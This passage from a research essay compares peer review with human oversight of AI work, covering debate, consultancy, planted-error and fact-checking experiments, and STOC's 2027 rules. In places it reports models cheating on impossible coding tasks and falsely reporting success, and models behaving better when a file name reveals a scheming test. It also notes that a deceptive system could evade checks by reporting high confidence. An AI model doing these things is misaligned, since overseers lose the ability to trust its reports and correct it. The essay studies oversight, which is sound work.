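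The suggestions did not help. In the first of two waves, participants who received them did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%). The researchers then improved the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared. One reason may be that many of the suggestions were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-specialist in a useful direction.

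Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that they could have given its wrong answer a probability of 100%.

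Some increase in confidence was reasonable. Suppose that a checker thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers. After finding nothing wrong, the checker should raise the probability to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.81.

The mistake is to treat finding no errors as strong evidence that there are none, when the search would probably have missed them. Peer reviewers can make the same mistake if they assume a paper has no flaws because they noticed none.

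### Rejecting an answer and finding its flaw

In a two-choice experiment, a person can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason and still get full marks. The BMJ experiments had a similar problem, since many reviewers recommended rejecting a paper after missing most of its errors. To test whether people find the real flaw, researchers need an answer key that describes it.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets, each containing correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems. Specialists checked the solutions and marked or described most of the errors.

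| Dataset | Contents | Solutions or arguments that specialists considered reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | AI-written answers to medical exam questions | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to graduate-level science questions, with flawed versions written by experts | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | AI-written step-by-step solutions to problems that apply theorems | 190 |
| Python650 | AI-written arguments for and against proposed computer programs | 1,266 |
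| CELS | AI-written answers in law, surgery and Lojban, checked sentence by sentence | 372 |

Researchers can use datasets of solutions with known errors to test whether a method of oversight leads judges to the actual error or just makes them more suspicious. They can also check whether a debater who attacks a flawed solution points to its real flaw or persuades the judge with a false one. An AI model that does badly on a dataset can take the place of the non-specialist, so researchers can run sandwiching experiments without human participants.

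In the first results, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct from flawed solutions to the science questions, but worse at naming the error. Finding the flaw was especially hard when an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In a set of such arguments about computer programs, the best model identified the problem 40% of the time and human programmers 26%. The programmers often disagreed, so some of these errors may not have had a single correct description.

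On the medical questions, one clinician correctly described 34% of the errors, compared with 80% for the best model. Another AI model judged whether each description matched the answer key, and a group of clinicians might have done better than one. Even so, a specialist checking AI-written medical answers alone found errors at close to the same rate as the BMJ's reviewers.

Other recent experiments measured false positives. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI explanation each and asked whether it contained an error. The AI was explaining whether behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, and the researchers had planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in some of the explanations. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had changed.

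| Experiment | Errors detected | Sound work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues' first paper, BMJ reviewers | 29% of major errors | Not measured |
| Recchia and colleagues' first experiment | 38% of wrong answers | About 18% of right answers |
| Park and colleagues: omissions | 39% | 15.5% |
| Park and colleagues: invented details | 66% | 15.5% |
| Park and colleagues: contradictions | 69% | 15.5% |
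| *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% |

(The 18% follows from participants' overall accuracy of 71% and their score on the questions the model got wrong.)

The BMJ's reviewers had the hardest of these tasks because they had to write down each error, while Park and colleagues' participants only had to answer yes or no. Some who said yes to a flawed explanation would have said yes to a sound one too, so the 39% for omissions overstates how many people noticed what was missing. Omissions were also the errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test.

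When the AI used a confident tone, this made participants in Park and colleagues' experiment less likely to report an error, but it did not make them trust the AI more. Participants who agreed with the AI's verdict also reported fewer errors, much as Emerson and colleagues' reviewers found fewer errors in a trial with a positive result. But Park and colleagues did not control who agreed, so some participants may have disagreed because they had noticed an error.

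### Debates with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate between two AI systems with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Like an author's reply to reviewers, consultancy involves no informed opponent.

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues summarize in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023, when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive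 Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

But consultancy is easy to beat. In these experiments the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score only 50%. A real AI adviser is usually right much more often. Recchia and colleagues argue that oversight methods should have to beat a model that argues for the answer it considers correct. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten one.

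Two more recent studies looked at judges who start with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after debates than after consultancy, but the mainstream group benefited more.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, and neither had access to hidden text. Judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

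The debate result is statistically significant but less impressive than the 16-point gain suggests. People who start below 50% on a two-choice question can improve a little just by guessing again. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which chance could explain with fewer than 100 judges in each group. A judge who is right 58% of the time also gives a noisy signal for training an AI system.

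Combining several judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), which fits the finding that discussion makes peer reviewers agree more without making them more reliable. Debate had less consistent effects on AI judges, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowering that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

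Human judges of debates also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to name the culprit in a detective story after reading an AI debate about it. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

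Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They also could not show that any one technique worked alone. Still, the effect did not disappear even though the other side had a chance to answer. The 30% of participants who could say which side the researchers had manipulated were less likely than the others to choose it.

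Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order the same within each, so the gap could reflect either a strong advantage for speaking first or two easier mysteries. The ICML trial did not find a first-speaker advantage among peer reviewers.

### Training on human approval

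In most of these experiments, the AI was not trained on the judges' decisions. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers harder for people to catch.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the highest satisfaction rating. In a test about advising shoppers, the model also used more unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements.

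Authors can learn what reviewers miss from only a few decisions a year, while a model in training can learn from many thousands. Detection rates measured on planted errors or on a model's ordinary mistakes may therefore overstate how often judges would catch the errors of a model trained against them.

### Evidence and verdicts as forms of help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for people and an AI together to outperform the AI alone. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine got 87.7% right. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people got 80.6%.

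The AI also reported its confidence in each verdict. For the 280 sentences where this was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy by

(0.713 − 0.605) × 280 / 1,918 = 0.016,

from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried different ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, helped most. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was about the same as without help (64.0% and 61.5%).

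Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence raised their accuracy further when the AI was right, to as much as 86%. But it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, like a one-round debate, had no measurable effect whether the AI was right or wrong. With evidence alone and a majority vote, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy across all the sentences.

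The result depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. Its overall accuracy implies about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the sentences sent to people. Nobody checked the other 125, because the AI's confidence in them was high. A deceptive system could avoid human checks by reporting high confidence. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

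The help stopped working as people improved. In a later round, participants from the same pool had more practice, and individual accuracy without help was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

The FactReview trial gave student reviewers verdicts and evidence together. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that mistaken verdicts could be a substantial drawback of such reports, and that it would be worth testing a report that lists evidence without giving a verdict on each claim.

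### Reviewers who know more than the author

People can also judge AI work on a problem they have already solved. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

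The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Unlike ordinary conference reviewers, they had spent months on the question. One of the agents had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that agent's paper, called this "a huge leap". Nguyen also recognised the paper's main method from earlier work, a connection that a non-specialist would probably have missed.

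AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents repeatedly had their drafts reviewed by another AI, which never recommended acceptance. But the AI reviews listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The human experts were better at saying which problems mattered most.

Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. It also can't show how much the human reviewers' extra knowledge contributed, because no ordinary conference reviewers assessed the same papers. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach to the question, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but the sample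 is only two research questions.

The agents also seem to have been honest. Kirgis and colleagues examined the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The experiment shows that well-informed reviewers can confidently reject weak work, but it doesn't show that they would catch an agent trying to deceive them. It also relied on people who had already worked on the question, and there won't be any such people for research that only an AI can do.

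## Arguments over applying peer review results to AI

Leike was optimistic that people should be able to evaluate alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) even when an AI has done it, because four short reviews are enough to judge a paper that took more than 1,000 hours to write. Pessimists reply that science depends less on reviewers than on honest authors and later work that corrects mistakes, and that people who oversee AI may not have either.

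### Authors who write for their reviewers

Like models trained on approval, authors benefit from whatever their reviewers accept. Some psychologists responded with p-hacking, which means analysing the data in many ways and reporting only the analysis that gave a significant result. Suppose that there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses will get at least one significant result with a probability of

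1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The reviewers see only that result, and nothing in the paper looks wrong.

On the pessimistic view, peer review gets credit for reliability that comes from authors' honesty. Most scientists want to know the truth and would report an inconvenient result even if no reviewer could have discovered it. A model trained on approval may have no such motive. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because no field offers a comparison with similar reviewers and dishonest authors. It applies less to mathematics, where reviewers can check each step and the easiest way to satisfy them is usually to write a correct proof.

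Honest and careful authors make any review process look better. For example, reviewers might catch 70% of flawed papers and wrongly reject 20% of sound ones. If 5% of submissions are flawed, about 2% of the papers they accept will be flawed. If 30% of submissions are flawed, about 14% of the papers accepted by the same reviewers will be flawed.

### Repeated submission

Authors can also send a rejected paper to another journal. In the example with 30% flawed submissions, if 100 papers are each reviewed once, reviewers accept nine of the 30 flawed papers and 56 of the 70 sound ones, so 14% of the accepted papers are flawed. If authors can submit each paper for up to five independent reviews and need only one acceptance, a flawed paper has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of being accepted. Nearly all the sound papers are accepted too, and 26% of the accepted papers are flawed. With unlimited attempts,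 that share would approach 30%, the same as among the submissions.

This assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If they all missed the same flaws, a paper rejected once would always be rejected, and the share would stay at 14%. Correlated errors therefore make resubmission less of a problem, although they make a panel of reviewers less useful.

The calculation also assumes that authors don't change the paper between submissions. In practice they revise it, which may remove the flaw or only hide it. Journals rarely know about earlier rejections, and other journals later published some of the trials with false data that Carlisle's journal had rejected.

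An AI system can make thousands of attempts, and training on approval resembles resubmission with feedback after every rejection. But its overseers can keep a record of all the attempts and decide how to combine the reviews. With the same reviewers, the rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Flawed papers accepted (of 30) | Sound papers accepted (of 70) | Share of accepted papers that are flawed |
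|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9 | 56 | 14% |
| Up to five attempts, one acceptance is enough | 25 | 70 | 26% |
| Five reviews, a majority must accept | 5 | 66 | 7% |
| Five reviews, all must accept | 0.07 | 23 | 0.3% |

Requiring unanimity rejects two-thirds of the sound papers. A journal could hardly do that to its authors, but a company might accept the loss if its AI can produce more work cheaply. The results in the last two rows depend even more than those in the second on reviewers making independent mistakes. If all five reviewers miss the same flaws, neither rule is any better than a single review.

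### Errors that survive review

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. It argues that even without deliberate sabotage, the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments.

The argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small, weak model implies about a much more capable one. If people reward wrong answers to such questions, AI agents will learn to give them, and human reviewers will tend to approve the resulting research.

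AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. The paper's example is an agent that tests whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the name, the name gives it evidence of a test, and it may behave better than usual. A reviewer checking the experimental design might never look at the file name. More capable systems may use arguments that people can't follow, and they can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

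Individually sound studies can be misleading if someone combines them badly. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of passing an unsafe model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and every study will pass the model if that theory is wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten studies pass an unsafe model is about 10%. This can happen even if the uncertainty reported for each study is correct.

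According to the paper, debate and similar methods of scalable oversight don't yet solve this problem. They divide a hard question into easier ones for people to judge, but a safety assessment also requires someone to work out how the answers depend on each other. Experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions.

Experiments support parts of this argument. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers harder to catch, and AI reviewers tend to miss the same planted errors. The paper also cites developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Those failures are easy to spot because any claim of success on an impossible task must be false. The tests show that models will misreport their work, but not that reviewers would miss the false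 reports on ordinary tasks.

It is less clear that AI research will contain more undetected errors than human research, because human authors also write for reviewers and share reviewers' assumptions. A strange mistake may be hard to anticipate, but once someone has found it, a program can search for it in every later experiment. The paper suggests a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would extend the planted-error experiments from single manuscripts to a body of evidence.

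### Peer review as a filter

Boudreau's synthesis of 52 published experiments is more favourable to peer review. Boudreau concludes that the experiments show "a functioning institution operating under binding constraints", which reliably filters out clearly inadequate work but struggles to rank good work, and that they don't support the view that peer review is highly ineffective. Basic flaws are easier to judge because they violate standards that most researchers in a field know, whereas ranking the best work requires predictions about questions that nobody has settled.

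Filtering may be the more important ability for AI oversight. A company deciding whether to rely on an AI's safety research needs to reject dangerous mistakes but can tolerate choosing the weaker of two sound proposals.

Some of the evidence that peer review filters out poor work is weaker than it looks. Boudreau cites a study by Cobey and colleagues (2020), who submitted an article that *Nature* had already published to 308 biomedical journals. Only four accepted it, and more than 94% rejected it. These rejections don't show that the journals can spot flawed science, because *Nature* had considered the article good enough to publish, and the other journals may have recognised it or found it unsuitable. Boudreau also cites Pier and colleagues as evidence that reviewers can identify poor grant proposals, although all the projects in their study eventually won funding.

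The synthesis excludes conference proceedings, so it omits the NeurIPS experiments. The committees in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment were no more consistent about rejections than about acceptances, relative to chance. None of the 52 experiments in the synthesis measured the true quality of the work, so "reliable" here mostly means that reviewers agreed or that they rejected papers with many planted errors.

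Peer review may also work best at filtering out papers by unskilled authors, because those papers tend to have several visible faults. A highly capable AI would rarely make basic errors, so its flawed work might contain only one serious flaw, of a kind that reviewers often miss.

Boudreau recommends using AI for filtering and people for ranking the better work, because the standards for filtering are easy to write down. This fits the results for AI reviewers, which were much better at finding planted errors than at predicting experts' preferences. But if the author and the reviewer are similar AI systems, the reviewer may miss exactly the errors that the author makes.

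### Evidence about the system that did the work

An evaluator can examine a piece of work or the process that produced it. Peer reviewers mostly examine the work, but people usually consider both. A scientist may trust a colleague's measurements partly because the colleague has been careful for years and has no reason to cheat. Such evidence is harder to get about a new AI system, but its overseers can investigate the system in ways that no journal could investigate an author.

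Developers could train an AI system on the easiest problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to predict its performance on problems that nobody can check. However, a system that has learned to be right and one that has learned to satisfy people may give the same answers wherever people judge well. They would differ only on the hardest problems, where nobody can tell which system is right. A system deliberately misleading its overseers could also behave well during the tests.

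Overseers can also save all of an AI's code, logs and written reasoning, which gives them another advantage over peer reviewers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because their intentions appear in that reasoning. Carlisle's work showed that an evaluator can find much more with the underlying records, though someone still has to read them carefully.

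Overseers can also run the same system many times. They could change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the conclusion changes, or secretly mix in tasks with known answers. If a system makes no errors on 100 such tasks, the overseers can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar tasks is below about 3%. This result is weak evidence about its error rate on different or harder tasks. Agreement between repeated runs is also weak evidence of accuracy, since copies of one system have the same misconceptions.

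An overseer can ask an AI as many questions as they like, whereas few journals encourage authors and reviewers to talk. But asking more questions did not make people more accurate in the conversations that Recchia and colleagues analysed. The overseer has to know what to ask and recognise a bad answer. An AI can point out a flaw that its overseer missed, but if it reports that the overseer missed nothing, the overseer may be unable to check.

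Control over incentives may be the greatest difference between peer review and checking an AI's work. A journal can't change what an author wants, and paying reviewers has had limited effects. Boudreau found only two published experiments on paying reviewers. In one, by Cotton and colleagues (2025), a medical journal offered $250 for each completed review. About 50% of invitations with the offer led to a review, compared with 42% without it, but editors saw no difference in quality.

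AI developers can directly change what a system is rewarded for, so they could reward it for pointing out errors in its own work. This helps only if they can tell real errors from invented ones, because otherwise the system will learn to report whatever errors they find convincing.

### Correction after publication

Science can recover from bad reviewing because researchers test and build on published results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once believed carried light waves. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. This kind of correction can take decades in any field, and it works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

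Many AI errors would also show up when people use the AI's work. A program that doesn't work will crash, and a bad marketing plan won't bring in customers. The people who relied on the AI can then try again. But if a safety assessment wrongly approves a dangerous system, the first sign of the error could be the harm that the assessment was supposed to prevent.

A simple model shows how much timing matters. Suppose that researchers would discover a particular error after five years on average and that relying on it would cause harm after one year on average. If each event has a constant chance of happening at any moment, the probability that discovery comes first is

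(1/5) / (1/5 + 1) = 0.17.

Waiting two years before relying on the result would raise the probability to 44%. If AI-run replications cut the average time to discovery to six months, it would be 67% even without a delay. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that slower deployment and faster replication can partly substitute for better reviewers.

Replication can only find errors that people can test for safely. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a small model, but they can't give a much more capable system a real chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would. Strategies and theories about future systems are even harder to evaluate, because people must often judge them by argument alone, and the history of philosophy suggests that argument can leave disagreements unresolved for centuries.

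The paper proposes testing AI research systems on completed projects whose results the systems have not seen. People would already know the right conclusion, so they could measure how often a system reaches it and how often reviewers notice when it doesn't. Like tests with planted errors, these tests would be most informative about future research that resembles the completed projects.

### STOC's rules for papers that authors may not understand

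Theoretical computer scientists already have to review papers whose human authors may know little about the work. STOC, a leading conference in the field, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. It therefore changed its rules for 2027.

STOC's 99-member programme committee also worried about the number of submissions. The conference received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC later posted a public list of 1,665. If three committee members read each paper, each member would read about 50, although outside reviewers share the work. ICLR has grown even faster, from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 60,000 for 2027.

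STOC limits each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names, and the conference posts every submission publicly, partly so that reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality. Public posting could also make resubmissions easier to spot, since other conferences can see that STOC did not accept a paper. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires proofs that allow full verification of a paper's main claims, but the committee promises only to read the first twelve pages after the title page.

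STOC's most unusual requirement is a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but a human author must be visible and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post by computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, supports the video as a check that at least one author understands the paper and as an obstacle to people who generate papers with a few prompts. Fortnow worries it will disadvantage authors who aren't native English speakers and reinforce unconscious biases. The experiments on authors' names and padded reviews give some reason for concern, since reviewers can mistake a good impression for quality.

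Knowing that a result is correct is also different from understanding it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on how well computers can approximate solutions to many hard problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently almost none of the results were yet understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

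STOC's reviewers could reject such a paper if its authors couldn't explain it, even though the theorem is true. That makes sense for a conference where researchers meet to learn from each other. For AI oversight, a computer-checked proof may be enough when people need only the theorem, but somebody has to understand the result if they need to decide what it implies about a system's safety.

STOC also asks authors to disclose substantial use of AI. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what a reviewer should do with this information, since authors are already responsible for errors and reviewers should look for them anyway. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, predicts that once universities use such statements to judge researchers, people will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. A group of theory faculty has instead proposed that hiring committees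 consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them.

The committee calls its rules experiments, but they apply to every submission, so there is no comparison group. It also introduced them all at once, which will make it hard to tell which ones worked. Submissions doubled despite the limit of five per author, and nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Authors will learn the committee's decisions on 1 February 2027.
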